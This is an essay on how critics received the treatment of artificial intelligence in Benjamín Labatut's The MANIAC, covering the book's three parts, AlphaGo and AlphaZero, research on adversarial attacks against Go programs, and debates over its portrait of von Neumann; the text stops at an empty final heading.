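# Critical reception of AI in Benjamín Labatut's The MANIAC

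## What The MANIAC says about artificial intelligence

*The MANIAC* is a book by the Chilean writer Benjamín Labatut about the mathematician John von Neumann and the thinking machines that came after him. It was the first book Labatut wrote in English, and Penguin Press published it on October 3, 2023, at 368 pages. Anagrama published the Spanish edition in Barcelona the same year, and Maikel Alexander Ramírez (2024) reviewed that edition in *Maniac by Benjamín Labatut*. Labatut's earlier *When We Cease to Understand the World*, a set of half-invented stories about scientists, was shortlisted for the International Booker Prize in 2021.

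*The MANIAC* came out ten months after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Christopher Nolan's film *Oppenheimer*, about the physicist who ran the atomic bomb laboratory at Los Alamos, had opened in July 2023. The book runs from the bomb to AI, both of which were already in the news, and the hosts of the podcast episode *Benjamín Labatut on The Maniac* asked him about the coincidence. The publisher made use of the timing in the blurb in Penguin Random House's *The MANIAC*, which describes a story about von Neumann's legacy and "the nascent age of AI". Labatut was less pleased. "It's better to announce something that may never happen," he said in Publishers Weekly's *Benjamín Labatut at the Limit of Thought* (2023).

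The book has three parts, each about one man. Critics disagreed about the last part, on the Go champion Lee Sedol, and readers still dispute the middle part's portrait of von Neumann.

### Ehrenfest and the "inhuman" intelligence

"Paul or The Discovery of the Irrational" is only about 25 pages long, according to the essay *Flattened by Genius*. A third-person narrator begins in September 1933, when the Austrian physicist Paul Ehrenfest shot his 15-year-old son Vassily, who had Down syndrome, and then himself. The narrator then recounts what led to the shootings: Ehrenfest's collapsing marriage, the Nazis' rise to power, and a physics he felt he could no longer follow. Ehrenfest was a friend of Einstein and had mediated in his quarrel with Niels Bohr over quantum mechanics. By 1931 he was writing to Bohr that he felt "in blind panic" about the subject, like an exhausted dog chasing the streetcar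 that carries its master away, according to the International Science Council's *“The Maniac” by Benjamin Labatut*.

Labatut's Ehrenfest also despairs at a new rationality he senses taking shape, "a profoundly inhuman form of intelligence" with no interest in what people need. The Millions' *The Truthful Distortions of ‘The MANIAC’* (2024) quotes the passage. The wording comes from the novel, but the grievance has some historical basis. In NPR's *Benjamín Labatut's novel 'The Maniac' follows an AI scientist* (2023), Labatut described a real letter in which Ehrenfest complains of a "mathematical plague" and of people like von Neumann.

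Ehrenfest died before anyone had built a programmable electronic computer. He feared a way of doing physics that replaced physical intuition with abstract mathematics. Labatut extends that fear first to a man and then to machines, and the whole book depends on that connection.

### Von Neumann and machines that reproduce

By far the longest part of *The MANIAC*, "John or the Mad Dreams of Reason", is about John von Neumann, who was born in Budapest in 1903 and worked on the foundations of mathematics, quantum mechanics, game theory, nuclear weapons and the design of computers. Adam Dalva, in *Benjamín Labatut Will Not Be Profiled*, describes it as a mock oral history of 238 pages with fourteen narrators. All were real people: von Neumann's mother, brother, daughter and two wives, the physicists Eugene Wigner and Richard Feynman, and various colleagues. Labatut made up nearly everything they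 say. Von Neumann himself doesn't narrate, and Labatut told Dalva that "monsters and gods should not be given a voice."

The testimony follows von Neumann's career in order. As a young man he joins David Hilbert's program to base all of mathematics on one consistent set of axioms. Kurt Gödel ruins the plan by proving that any consistent system of axioms rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. Von Neumann then works on the bomb at Los Alamos, where people play chess and Go, and later on game theory and the doctrine of mutual assured destruction, under which two nuclear powers refrain from attacking because each can destroy the other. After the war he builds a computer in Princeton. Engineers at Los Alamos followed its design for MANIAC I, the Mathematical Analyzer, Numerical Integrator and Automatic Computer, which ran calculations for the hydrogen bomb. The book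 takes its title from that machine, and Publishers Weekly's *The Maniac* (2023) reads the title as a name for von Neumann too.

Artificial intelligence itself enters late in this part, under the heading "Ghosts in the Machine". The biologist Sydney Brenner talks about von Neumann's self-reproducing automaton, a theoretical machine that can build a copy of itself. The machine carries a description of its own parts, which it follows to build a second machine. It then copies the description into the second machine so that it can reproduce too. Von Neumann worked this out before biologists understood how DNA does something similar. In the book, he goes on to imagine such machines spreading through the universe.

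After Brenner, Labatut turns to Nils Aall Barricelli, a mathematician who in the 1950s used the Princeton computer to breed digital organisms, which were strings of numbers that copied themselves, mutated and competed for room in the computer's memory. Barricelli narrates as an embittered rival who insists that he is not mad. Together, the two chapters present the idea that people might grow an intelligence instead of designing one, and the rest of the book depends on this idea.

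Labatut uses von Neumann's death from cancer in 1957 to look ahead to artificial intelligence. On his deathbed, von Neumann is asked what a machine would need in order to resemble a human mind. He answers that it would have to grow by itself, learn to use language freely, and play, "like a child". Labatut also has him call gods a biological necessity and suggest that technology must fill the place they have left. Not all of this comes from von Neumann. The closing pages of his story rework his 1955 essay "Can We Survive Technology?", but The Millions points out that a striking line there, which compares technology to a spider's web, is Labatut's own.

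### Lee Sedol and the program he faced

The last part, "Lee or The Delusions of Artificial Intelligence", jumps to 2016 and returns to the third person for about 80 pages. Its style is close to reportage, and one of Labatut's sources was the 2017 documentary *AlphaGo*. He follows Demis Hassabis, a childhood chess prodigy who co-founded the AI company DeepMind, and AlphaGo, his team's Go-playing program. He also goes back to 1997, when the chess champion Garry Kasparov lost to IBM's computer Deep Blue and suspected that a human was hidden in the machine. The narrator still reports people's private thoughts, though, as when Hassabis thinks, "Our monkey brains had taken us as far as they could."

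Go is a board game for two players, who place black and white stones on a 19-by-19 grid to surround territory. The rules are short, but the game is difficult because so many different games are possible. *Mastering the Game of Go with Deep Neural Networks and Tree Search* (Silver, Huang et al., 2016) gives about 250 legal moves for a typical position and about 150 turns for a typical game, compared with 35 and 80 for chess. That makes roughly 10^360 possible sequences of moves in Go and 10^123 in chess. No computer can check them all, so a program must limit itself to a few moves at each turn and judge positions without playing the game to its end. Programmers had written rules by hand for judging chess positions, but nobody had managed this well for Go.

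DeepMind's team trained neural networks, programs whose behavior depends on millions of adjustable numbers, to do both jobs. The training went in stages:

1. The first network learned from people. The team showed it 30 million positions from games on an internet Go server and adjusted it until it could predict the human player's next move. It got 57 percent right on positions it had not seen; the best earlier program managed 44 percent.
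2. A copy of that network then improved by self-play, which means playing games against versions of itself. A win counted as +1 and a loss as −1, and after each batch of games the training procedure made the moves from won games likelier and those from lost games less likely. The improved copy beat the original in more than 80 percent of their games.
3. A second kind of network, the value network, learned to look at a position and estimate the chance of winning from there. The team's first attempt failed. Neighboring positions in one game differ by a single stone and share the same result, so the network simply memorized results. The team fixed this by generating 30 million new self-play games and taking one position from each.

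During a match, AlphaGo chose each move by searching through many possible continuations. The search favored moves that had scored well so far and gave a bonus to moves that the policy network, which proposes moves, rated as likely. The bonus shrank each time the search tried a move, so that other moves were tried too. When a continuation reached a new position, AlphaGo scored it by mixing the value network's estimate with the result of a quick simulated game. When the search ended, AlphaGo played the move it had explored most often.

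The MANIAC is a book about inhuman intelligence, but AlphaGo relied partly on human habits of play. Its self-play network was the stronger player, yet its search worked better when the moves were proposed by the network that had only imitated people. Silver and colleagues guessed that this was because human players consider a more varied range of good moves, while the stronger network focused on a single best one.

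This version beat Fan Hui, the European champion, by five games to none in October 2015. Silver and Hassabis (2016) recalled in *AlphaGo* that experts had expected a win over a top professional to take at least another ten years.

### Move 37, Move 78 and AlphaZero

Lee Sedol was a much harder opponent, with 18 world titles and a reputation for inventive, aggressive play. He played a strengthened AlphaGo in Seoul from March 9 to 15, 2016, and lost four games to one. More than 200 million people watched, according to Google DeepMind's *AlphaGo*.

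Most of the drama in the match, and in Labatut's telling, comes from two moves. AlphaGo played Move 37 in the second game, a move hardly any professional would have considered. Google put the chance of a human playing it at 1 in 10,000. Lee took unusually long to answer it, and AlphaGo won the game. In the fourth game Lee played Move 78, which later became known as "God's Touch". Google gave it the same odds, and Lee won. These figures measure how rare a move is among human players, not how good it is. Move 37 was remarkable because AlphaGo's search chose it despite its rarity and the move worked. It persuaded Lee, who said, "Surely, AlphaGo is creative."

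On NPR, Labatut went further and said two moves had "never been considered in the entire history of humanity". The odds support only a weaker claim, since a move that one player in ten thousand might choose is very unusual but still within human play, and a human played one of the two. DeepMind was also more restrained than Labatut about what the result meant. After the match, it called AlphaGo one small but significant step and said a machine with the full range of human intellectual abilities was a long way off.

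Marginal Revolution's *The Maniac* (2024) recounts that Labatut also covers how a successor program called Master defeated Ke Jie, a younger champion, who described it as a god of Go. Lee retired in November 2019, calling AI "an entity that cannot be defeated".

The book ends with AlphaZero, which DeepMind announced in December 2017. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes how the program learned without human games, starting from the rules and random play. A single network gave a probability for each move and a forecast of the result. AlphaZero played itself, using a search to choose each move. After the games, the training procedure adjusted the network to bring its forecasts closer to the actual results and its move probabilities closer to the search's choices. As the network improved, so did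 the search, which gave the network better moves to learn from.

The same method worked for Go, chess and shogi (Japanese chess), with a separate copy trained for each game. After eight hours of training, AlphaZero had passed the version of AlphaGo that beat Lee. It used some 5,000 specialized chips to generate practice games, so hardware explains a good deal of the speed. In 100 games against Stockfish, a champion chess program, AlphaZero won 28, drew 72 and lost none. *Learning to Play (2026)*, a text on reinforcement learning and games, calls it the first program to be both general and strong.

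AlphaZero is an almost perfect last character for Labatut's story. AlphaGo had begun by copying people, but AlphaZero became stronger with no human games to copy. It did so by playing, which is what the novel's dying von Neumann had asked for.

### What Labatut said about the book

An author's statement in *The MANIAC* calls it "a work of fiction based on fact". Labatut dislikes the word "novel" and told Publishers Weekly that he would be ashamed when people used it. He described his method to Dalva: "I get as close as I can to reality, and then step back." In Lampoon Magazine's *Benjamín Labatut*, he said that he does not understand mathematics and has no gift for it, and that he writes "fiction and clearly nothing else".

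Labatut was frank about wanting to alarm people. He told Publishers Weekly that he hoped readers would "be turned on and have a panic attack at the same time", and in August 2023 he told the Telegraph that anyone not having panic attacks about AI and climate change had not been paying attention. But he made no forecast. When Lampoon Magazine asked him about fear of the future, he advised the interviewer to forget about the future, since people chart it mainly to calm themselves down.

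Labatut describes AI both as something alien and as something that carries human traits. He called the computer a "new god" in an interview with Lampoon Magazine, and on NPR he said AlphaGo had shown Lee a new kind of beauty, which Lee found terrifying. But in the Lampoon interview he also said that people are pushing a part of themselves into these machines, including their prejudices and delirium, and that anyone looking for a being of pure logic will find it haunted by the same ghosts as its makers.

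## How critics judged the book's dread of AI and its AlphaGo chapter

Reviewers of *The MANIAC* paid more attention to the alien side of Labatut's picture of AI than to the human ghosts he finds in it. Most of them liked the book, and many found it frightening. The Kirkus Reviews critic wrote that "the prevailing mood is dread" and took the AlphaGo matches as a hint of what a future driven by AI might look like. Killian Fox called the book "darkly fascinating" in one of the Guardian's two reviews, and Dan Rockmore still called it unsettling in *The Quantum Chaos of Literature* (2025), published in The New York Review of Books. Critics disagreed about whether this dread has much to do with actual machines, and about whether the last part, on Lee Sedol and AlphaGo, is the book's best or its weakest.

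### How seriously to take the dread

Ed Simon (2023), in *Nightmares of Reason*, took the book's dread of AI very seriously. Writing for the Los Angeles Review of Books, he argued that von Neumann matters less to the book than his dying obsession with machines that surpass their makers. Simon put AlphaGo at the end of a long line of imagined thinking machines that includes the Brazen Head, a talking metal head that, according to legend, the 13th-century friar Roger Bacon made. He also grouped AI with nuclear weapons and climate change as cases of logic pushed until it turns into madness. That description fits mutual assured destruction, in which strategists reasoned their way into threatening everyone's death, much better than it fits AlphaGo, which won a board game by the rules and didn't require anyone to accept anything monstrous to build it. Simon's reading depends on later machines that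 the book only hints at.

Guy Stevenson, in *The Other Physicist* (2023), a review for the Literary Review, thinks Labatut has found a "chilling way to dramatise our contemporary fears", because those fears are easier to understand when the people who built the bomb and the computer talk about them. He quotes Lee's description of losing to a machine, "a novel form of torture", and thinks it aptly summarises the helplessness people feel about AI. Stevenson mistakenly places the Go match in the book's prologue, when it fills the last part. The error matters a little because a reader who met Lee first would come to von Neumann already knowing where the story leads.

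The reviewer for The Millions admired the book's "creeping, Lovecraftian unease" and then tested it on an image generator. Labatut has also written about a Bosch painting in which a doctor cuts open a man's head, so the reviewer asked for a picture of a doctor putting a flower into a man's head. Most of the pictures came out wrong. One showed a sinister figure with a cane facing an old scholar, which the reviewer took to represent the novel's dilemma. Because the reviewer both chose the picture and interpreted it, the experiment is better evidence of how the book affects its readers than of anything about AI.

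Charles Barbour of Western Sydney University resisted the book's dread of AI. In *Nuclear bombs, AI and the madness of reason*, he wrote of "apocalyptic fantasies" in which people can only tremble before new mechanical gods. He replied that *The MANIAC* is a novel, so a human being has put the machines inside a story, and that a computer can do nothing without being told what to do. But writing a novel about a danger doesn't reduce it. His second point is weak against this book, because DeepMind's engineers gave AlphaZero the rules of chess and a way to learn, but nobody told it how to play well.

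Ben Cosman objected on political grounds in the Cleveland Review of Books that the book punishes individual scientists but suggests no way for people to restrain technology together, so that progress looks like fate. Adam Fales answered him in Full Stop, arguing that people made the forces that now escape their control and that the book has no all-knowing voice that could declare the outcome inevitable. This is a good defense of the von Neumann part, where the witnesses contradict one another, but a weaker one of the AlphaGo part, where one narrator takes over and each program gives way to a stronger one until the last page.

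Jordan Ecker's *Inhuman Intelligence* (2025), a second piece on the book in the Cleveland Review of Books, approached it through the problem of alignment, or keeping an AI's aims in line with human ones. Ecker reviewed it together with Beverley Best's *The Automatic Fetish*, a study of Marx's *Capital*, and objected that Labatut fails to see that an alien intelligence already governs the world, a view that makes Labatut's fear reasonable but late. Given the pairing, Ecker presumably means capitalism.

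### The case for the AlphaGo chapter

Becca Rothfeld called the AlphaGo chapter the book's "most extraordinary segment" in the Washington Post review that Picciano's *New Book* reprints. Her reason is that Lee, like all of Labatut's people, cares desperately, and he picks apart each of his games, even the ones he wins. AlphaGo doesn't care, never tires and has no taste for beauty, which in Rothfeld's view makes it boring. She thinks the match's huge audience tuned in to watch the human. She argues that effort and failure give art its meaning, so anything like art that a computer makes is an "ersatz imitation".

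This is a claim about value, so a stronger program could not refute it. But Go players did not treat AlphaGo's moves as imitations. In *AI Finds A Way* (2026), a collection of anecdotes about surprising AI behavior, Marc Lanctot, one of AlphaGo's developers, recalls his delight at a 2023 paper by Shin and colleagues, which found that human players had improved because of creative moves by superhuman programs. It is hard to see how players could have learned new ideas from programs that only copied old ones.

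Tom McCarthy called the chapter "gripping" in The New York Times. According to the excerpts on Book Marks, he wondered what the book gained by presenting itself as fiction when a small change would have made it long-form journalism, but he stopped caring about the label in what he considered the best passages, including the match. Simon called the chapter "riveting" and praised Penguin's editors for letting a novel end with 84 pages on board game strategy.

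Sasha Frere-Jones liked the chapter but had little patience for the rest of the book. In his 4Columns review, he calls the book "fanfic" about famous scientists and says it is nearly all description, with hardly any scenes. He thought the Go match was the book's most efficient story and admired its rhythm. In his account, the ending hurts because the match lets readers hope that people, though weaker than machines, have an openness that machines can't copy, and AlphaZero then removes that hope. He added that AlphaZero is "real and just as powerful as Labatut suggests".

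Frere-Jones is right about AlphaZero's strength, though it played only three board games. His further remark that AlphaZero can be as chaotic as any human has much less support.

*Maniacal Visions*, a 2023 review in Plough, says the chapter "redeems the book". It draws the moral that machines may seem to threaten our command of reason, but responsibility stays with people. Its example is Move 78, which it links to the poet Wendell Berry's advice to do something every day that "won't compute". One problem with this attractive reading is that Google rated Move 37, which a computer played, just as unlikely as Move 78.

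### The case against it

In *The Unruly Limits of Materialism in “The MANIAC”* (Chicago Review of Books, 2023), Garrett Biggs wrote that the AlphaGo chapter "falls flat". He accepted the match as a natural end to the story but found that Lee and Demis Hassabis lack von Neumann's mystique. He suggested that it may be too early to make a myth of Hassabis, whom he had heard on a podcast that year. Biggs also disliked the narrator's comments. He thought the novel stops working and begins to sound like "a stale thinkpiece" when Labatut describes AI as "a future that inspires hope and horror".

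The novelist Chris Farnsworth, reviewing the book for Book and Film Globe, thought the AlphaGo chapter's stakes were too small because AlphaGo ruins only one man, after von Neumann had gambled with the lives of everyone on Earth. Farnsworth wrote of Labatut, "He finally reveals the dark god, and it's a glorified video game." He also accused people who see a mind in a chatbot of the pathetic fallacy, a literary term for attributing human feelings to things that have none. He was most frightened by the possibility that von Neumann was wrong and nothing is coming to replace humanity.

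The charge fits the Millions reviewer's picture of the man with the cane better than it fits Labatut's AlphaGo, because the passage Rothfeld quotes describes the program mainly by what it lacks, such as hesitation, weariness and self-doubt.

Farnsworth also got several facts wrong. He dates the match to 2019, the year Lee retired, instead of 2016. He groups AlphaGo with large language models trained on millions of books and images, but AlphaGo was not a language model. He also wrongly describes AI as a set of "highly sophisticated decision trees", when AlphaGo and language models both depend on neural networks.

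*Prisoners of Logic*, a review in Dispatches, used an earlier passage of the book to question its ending. In that passage, Labatut has the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who founded game theory with von Neumann, admit that the mathematics guarantees a rational course of action only for two players with directly opposed goals. Go is such a game, so AlphaGo's win does not resolve Morgenstern's doubt, and the reviewer questioned whether the chapter adds anything about the world outside the game. This was the most precise objection any critic raised. The reviewer also found Labatut's narration so close to that of the 2017 documentary *AlphaGo* that it was sometimes hard to tell what set his version apart.

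| Critic | Outlet | Date | Judgment on the AI material |
|---|---|---|---|
| Becca Rothfeld | The Washington Post | September 21, 2023 | The book's "most extraordinary segment" |
| Sasha Frere-Jones | 4Columns | September 22, 2023 | The most efficient story in a flawed book |
| Tom McCarthy | The New York Times | September 29, 2023 | "Gripping" |
| Garrett Biggs | Chicago Review of Books | October 16, 2023 | "Falls flat" |
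| Ed Simon | Los Angeles Review of Books | November 25, 2023 | "Riveting", and a fitting end |
| Guy Stevenson | Literary Review | 2023 | A chilling way to dramatize current fears |
| Chris Farnsworth | Book and Film Globe | 2023 | Not frightening enough |

These verdicts seem to depend more on what the critics thought of the von Neumann part than on what they thought of AI. Biggs called the chorus of narrators "Labatut at his best", the Dispatches reviewer found several of its voices thrilling, and Farnsworth liked the pages on von Neumann's genius most. The Go chapter disappointed all three. Frere-Jones thought nearly everyone in the chorus sounded alike, and the Plough reviewer warned that Labatut's mixture of fact and invention can leave readers in a "bewildered haze", but both welcomed the Go chapter's plain story about one contest. Sam Byers complained in the Guardian that Labatut "spreads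 himself too thin" across too many years and voices, a fault the Go chapter mostly avoids. Rothfeld is an exception, since she admired the whole book. Critics' opinions of the chapter are therefore poor evidence of whether Labatut got AI right or exaggerated.

### First glimmer of AI or cousin of Deep Blue

Some of the chapter's grandest language comes from people who watched the match. Biggs quotes the certificate in which South Korea's Go association credited AlphaGo with reaching "a level close to the territory of divinity", and another Go champion called Lee's Move 78 divine. But Labatut chose to build the chapter around such language, and Biggs doubted in October 2023 that anyone could yet say whether the program deserved it. He wrote that AlphaGo might be the first glimmer of true artificial intelligence or a "souped-up cousin" of the chess computer Deep Blue.

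Both programs searched ahead through possible moves. People wrote Deep Blue's rules for judging a position, while AlphaGo learned to judge positions from games. Biggs's question is, in effect, how much that learning mattered.

Research on KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, gives a reason for doubt. KataGo trains by self-play, much as AlphaZero did. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained a second program solely to beat KataGo. This program played against frozen copies of KataGo, first early, weak ones and later the strongest, and learned only from its own moves. When it searched ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies.

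The first opponent won 99.9 percent of its games against KataGo playing without search. It got KataGo to pass too soon, which ended the game while the opponent was ahead on points. That was close to a technicality, so the team added a rule that blocked the trick and trained a new opponent, which found a deeper flaw. The new opponent gets KataGo to build a large ring of stones and then captures the ring. KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning typically stays above 99 percent for most of the game, and often drops only one move before the capture. With enough search to outplay the best humans, KataGo lost 97 percent of 1,000 games against this opponent. With ten million steps of search per move, which can take over an hour on a powerful home computer, it still lost 72 percent of 50 games.

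The program that did this is bad enough at Go to lose to amateurs. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the team, learned the trick by studying its games. Without computer help, he won more than 90 percent of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot, and he won even after giving it a nine-stone head start. Other people have used the trick against several other leading Go programs. Wang and colleagues also describe parallel work by Timbers and colleagues, who trained an opponent that won 65 percent of its games against a replica of AlphaZero, with the replica at a setting that Wang and colleagues put at the level of a top-200 professional or better.

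Repairing the flaw proved difficult. KataGo's developer began adding ring positions to its training in December 2022. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested this defense and two others:

- **Training on ring positions:** a new opponent still beat the May 2024 version of KataGo in 56 percent of games, even when KataGo searched heavily.
- **Repeated rounds of attack and defense:** after nine rounds KataGo could beat all the earlier attackers. A new one then won 81 percent of games at a moderate search setting, after training with less than 5 percent of the defender's computing.
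- **A different type of neural network:** the ring attack worked on that too.

Self-play remained a likely cause, because a program that plays only against a copy of itself may never explore the positions that a different opponent would create.

This counts against Labatut's ending, in which a machine becomes godlike by playing alone. His chapter treats AlphaGo's lack of self-doubt as part of what makes it terrifying, but misplaced confidence was KataGo's weakness in the games it lost. Lee's remark about an entity that "cannot be defeated" was also too strong, though it remains a fair description of ordinary play. Go enthusiasts and professionals had used KataGo since 2019, and Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had exploited the flaw before they did.

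DeepMind's later systems are the evidence on the other side. *From games to biology and beyond* (Hassabis, 2026) lists a decade of results that it traces to AlphaGo, though Hassabis heads the company and has an interest in making the list long. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins and earned him and John Jumper a Nobel Prize in 2024, is only loosely related to AlphaGo, because it learned from known protein structures and not from self-play. AlphaProof is much more closely related. It proves mathematical statements using language models together with AlphaZero's search and trial-and-error learning. With a companion program for geometry, it reached silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school students. In 2025 a version of Google's Gemini model reached gold-medal standard with an approach that Hassabis says was inspired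 by AlphaGo. AlphaEvolve, which searches for better computer code, found a new way to multiply matrices, a basic operation in neural networks.

The first of Biggs's two guesses has held up better, because Deep Blue's handwritten chess knowledge led to nothing comparable. Farnsworth's claim that AI programs have "yet to create anything a human cannot" looks weaker now that AlphaEvolve has found a method that mathematicians had missed.

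A narrower form of the Dispatches objection still holds. The method did work beyond two-player games, in mathematics and programming. But a computer can check a formal proof or time a piece of code, much as it can score a game of Go, so a program has a clear result to learn from. Wars and elections give no such result, so AlphaGo's victory is little evidence of how AI would perform in them.

Hassabis writes that Move 37 was a glimpse of creativity, but that true invention would mean coming up with a game as deep and elegant as Go. Farnsworth describes Lee as "a quivering wreck" after the match, but Lee, now an adjunct professor, calls AlphaGo a "roadmap from the future" in Hassabis's article.

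## Does the book make myths of von Neumann and the machine?

Labatut gives his von Neumann many of the traits that he later gives AlphaGo. In the book, von Neumann's tutor Gábor Szegő describes "a sinister, machinelike intelligence", and *Like the Web Is Part of the Spider*, a review in Issues in Science and Technology, says such descriptions sound like an AI. A reader who finds von Neumann exaggerated therefore has some reason to distrust the portrayal of AlphaGo too. Some critics complained that Labatut had turned a mathematician who worked with many other people into a lone, doomed genius, and others that he had turned technology into a force nobody can restrain.

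### The lone genius and his sidekicks

Alma Steingart, a historian of mathematics at Columbia University, made the first complaint most fully in *Benjamin Labatut, The MANIAC* (2024), written for the British Journal for the History of Science. She says popular stories about mathematicians have a "holy trinity" of reclusive genius, madness and religion. Her example is *Pi*, Darren Aronofsky's 1998 film about a mathematician who goes mad looking for certain order in the world. In Labatut's variation, geniuses who choose science over religion lose their minds when they reach the limits of reason.

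Steingart thinks Labatut's book returns to the lone male genius, a picture that historians of science have worked hard to replace with one of people working together. She sees the other characters as "sidekicks" whose job is to show how brilliant von Neumann was. She doesn't deny his brilliance, but she thinks good history shows the conditions in which such people flourish, while Labatut's von Neumann seems to live outside any time or place.

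She also objects to the book's portrayal of mathematicians as mad, saying they are no more likely to be mentally ill than doctors or plumbers, though she gives no figures. She blames mathematicians for some of the legend, since their profession rewards awkward obsessives who would struggle to get jobs as historians. And she rejects the sharp line between science and religious belief that Labatut needs for his plot, in which Gödel's theorem destroys von Neumann's faith in reason and he looks for something beyond it on his deathbed.

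The record supports her on Gödel. Within weeks of hearing Gödel's first result in 1930, von Neumann worked out for himself that a consistent system of this kind can't prove its own consistency, and he wrote to Gödel, who had already found the same thing. He then left the foundations of mathematics, but he seems only to have changed subjects, since he spent much of the 1930s on quantum theory and on the algebras that mathematicians now name after him. In the book, by contrast, Wigner says he was always afraid for his friend "from Gödel onward".

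Steingart is less fair about Ehrenfest. She says his suicide comes from inner turmoil and isn't a response to a hostile world, but Labatut's Ehrenfest hears the irrational in Hitler Youth chants on the radio as well as in his colleagues' papers. The Dispatches reviewer adds that Ehrenfest believed he could no longer provide for or protect his son. Steingart still admires the research and Labatut's gift for explaining difficult theories, and she thinks even historians would enjoy the book once they had forgotten much of what they know.

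Adam Kirsch's *The Smartest Man Who Ever Lived* (2023), in The Atlantic, takes a similar view. Its subheading says that Labatut turns von Neumann into "a scientific demon". An unsigned extract on Book Marks, almost certainly from the same review, says Labatut's "greatest departure from biographical fact" may be the idea of von Neumann as a Faustian figure who went beyond the limits of knowledge and became both more and less than human. In The New York Review of Books, Dan Rockmore suggested that readers like this kind of story because, if genius makes people lose their friends and families, the rest of us can feel better about not having it.

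Labatut's narrator also calls von Neumann the smartest human being of the 20th century, and the Dispatches reviewer asked what "flawed measure of intelligence" he was using. Simon, however, said the book makes the claim seem "anything but histrionic", and The Hedgehog Review (2023) said the biographical facts supported it.

The legend of von Neumann's intellect long predates the book. The physicist Hans Bethe wondered whether a brain like von Neumann's belonged to a species superior to man. The New Republic retells a story in which someone asks Wigner why Hungary produced so many geniuses in his generation, and Wigner replies that it produced only one. In his memoirs, though, Wigner wrote that nobody he knew had a quicker mind than von Neumann, but that Einstein's understanding was deeper. So it is fair to call von Neumann the smartest if that means the quickest, but doubtful that the word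 fits everything else people mean by intelligence.

The best reply to the charge of hero worship came from The Stinging Fly, an Irish literary magazine. Its reviewer pointed out that von Neumann's family and friends do most of the talking and don't hide his faults. His second wife, Klára Dán, says he could be "incredibly cruel without realizing it" and that he never forgot an insult. "If this is hagiography, it's a strange genre of it," the reviewer wrote. The reviewer was partly answering critics who dismissed the book as "fanfic", although Frere-Jones, who used the word, had added that it was no insult.

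The Dispatches reviewer liked Dán's chapters best because Dán treats the scientists as people. She walks the Princeton woods with a rifle, thinking how easily a hunter could pick off such self-absorbed men. When von Neumann can't be bothered to open the garage door, she locks him out of his study and threatens to burn his papers.

This answers the charge that Labatut worships von Neumann, but not Steingart's criticism, because a book can be harsh about its central figure and still give everyone else little to do except talk about him. Protean's *The Dream of Reason Brings Forth Monsters* suggests that the many voices in some ways reflect how modern science works, as a collaboration. But the narrators mostly describe von Neumann, and we see much less of them working together on a problem. Barricelli is the clearest exception, since he has a project of his own and resents von Neumann's place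 in it.

The charge about madness is weaker. Both in the book and in fact, von Neumann was sociable, cheerful and practical for most of his life, so he is a poor match for the tormented recluse of *Pi*. The Hedgehog Review called him a peculiar kind of maniac, one whom reality held "completely in its grip". In the nuclear chapters, he frightens people because he reasons clearly toward killing millions.

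### Who built the MANIAC

The computer in the title is a good test of Steingart's complaint, because we know a lot about who made it. The Princeton machine belonged to the Institute for Advanced Study, and its Los Alamos descendant, MANIAC I, began running in March 1952.

| Work | Main people |
|---|---|
| Stored-program design, 1945 | Von Neumann wrote the report, drawing on discussions with J. Presper Eckert, John Mauchly and others |
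| Detailed plan for the Princeton machine, 1946 | Arthur Burks, Herman Goldstine and von Neumann |
| Building the Princeton machine | Julian Bigelow, then James Pomerene, with a team of engineers |
| Building MANIAC I | Nicholas Metropolis, with James Richardson as chief engineer |
| Programs for MANIAC I | Mary Tsingou, Arianna Rosenbluth, Paul Stein, Mark Wells and others |

The 1945 report described a computer that keeps its instructions in the same memory as its data, so people can give it a new task without rewiring it. The report carried only von Neumann's name, although Eckert and Mauchly, who were building computers at the University of Pennsylvania, had worked on the same ideas. People still call the design "von Neumann architecture." He had a large share in the design, and he also found the money and persuaded the Institute, a home for theorists, to let engineers in, but he didn't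 build the machine himself.

Labatut divides the credit for the computer unevenly. He lets Bigelow describe how it was built, which is more than most popular accounts do for an engineer, but neither Metropolis nor Goldstine gets a chapter. Labatut's Feynman says that the bomb and the computer arose together because of "one man's monomania". Reviewers repeated the simpler story that credits von Neumann. The Dispatches reviewer says he built the device, and The Hedgehog Review says he developed it. Protean dates the MANIAC's first job, a hydrogen bomb calculation, to the summer of 1951. That date fits the Princeton machine, but the Los Alamos machine wasn't running yet.

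Even the title depends on shifting credit from Metropolis to von Neumann. In The Jewish Chronicle's *The Maniac review* (2023), Alun David called the book clichéd and noted how neatly the computer's name supports Labatut's picture of a "manic" von Neumann. But Metropolis chose the name, and he said he hoped it would end silly acronyms for computers.

Klára Dán is a harder case. The Millions calls her the lead programmer of MANIAC I, The Stinging Fly calls her one of the first computer programmers, and Dispatches calls her the first woman to write modern computer code. In The Conversation, Barbour said she was behind some of the century's most important technological advances. Her best-documented work was in 1948, when she wrote code for an earlier computer, ENIAC, to simulate neutrons in a nuclear bomb. Six women had already programmed ENIAC by setting its switches and cables, so Dispatches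 is right only if "modern" means code that the machine reads as a list of instructions.

Dán deserves the attention, and Labatut gives her some of the book's best pages, but making her stand for all the programmers repeats the problem on a smaller scale. Tsingou programmed a famous early physics simulation on MANIAC I. Stein, Wells and their colleagues wrote the program that made it the first computer to beat a person at a game like chess, on a reduced board and against a beginner. That team would have been worth including in a book that ends with AlphaGo. In a review excerpted on Book Marks, Tom McCarthy complained that women are "bit players" in the book, though he allowed that Labatut gives them more wisdom than the men.

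Von Neumann gets undue credit elsewhere too. David says he coined the phrase "mutually assured destruction", but the usual credit goes to the strategist Donald Brennan, who came up with it in the 1960s, after von Neumann's death. The mistake obscures the fact that von Neumann for years favored attacking the Soviet Union before it could build up its arsenal, which is close to the opposite of the stable standoff the phrase describes.

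Steingart's charge holds for the machines. Labatut didn't start the habit of crediting them to one man, and he gives readers a few ways to resist it, but his plot needs one mind to link the bomb to AI. Kirsch warned at the start of his review that no single scientist can be credited with the computer or blamed for it. Replacing von Neumann with someone else doesn't solve the problem. Christianity Today's *The Man Who Delivered the Computer* reviews a book by the novelist Jane Smiley that credits the physicist John Atanasoff, and calls the book's title, *The Man Who Invented the Computer*, its main flaw.

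### Could anyone have stopped it?

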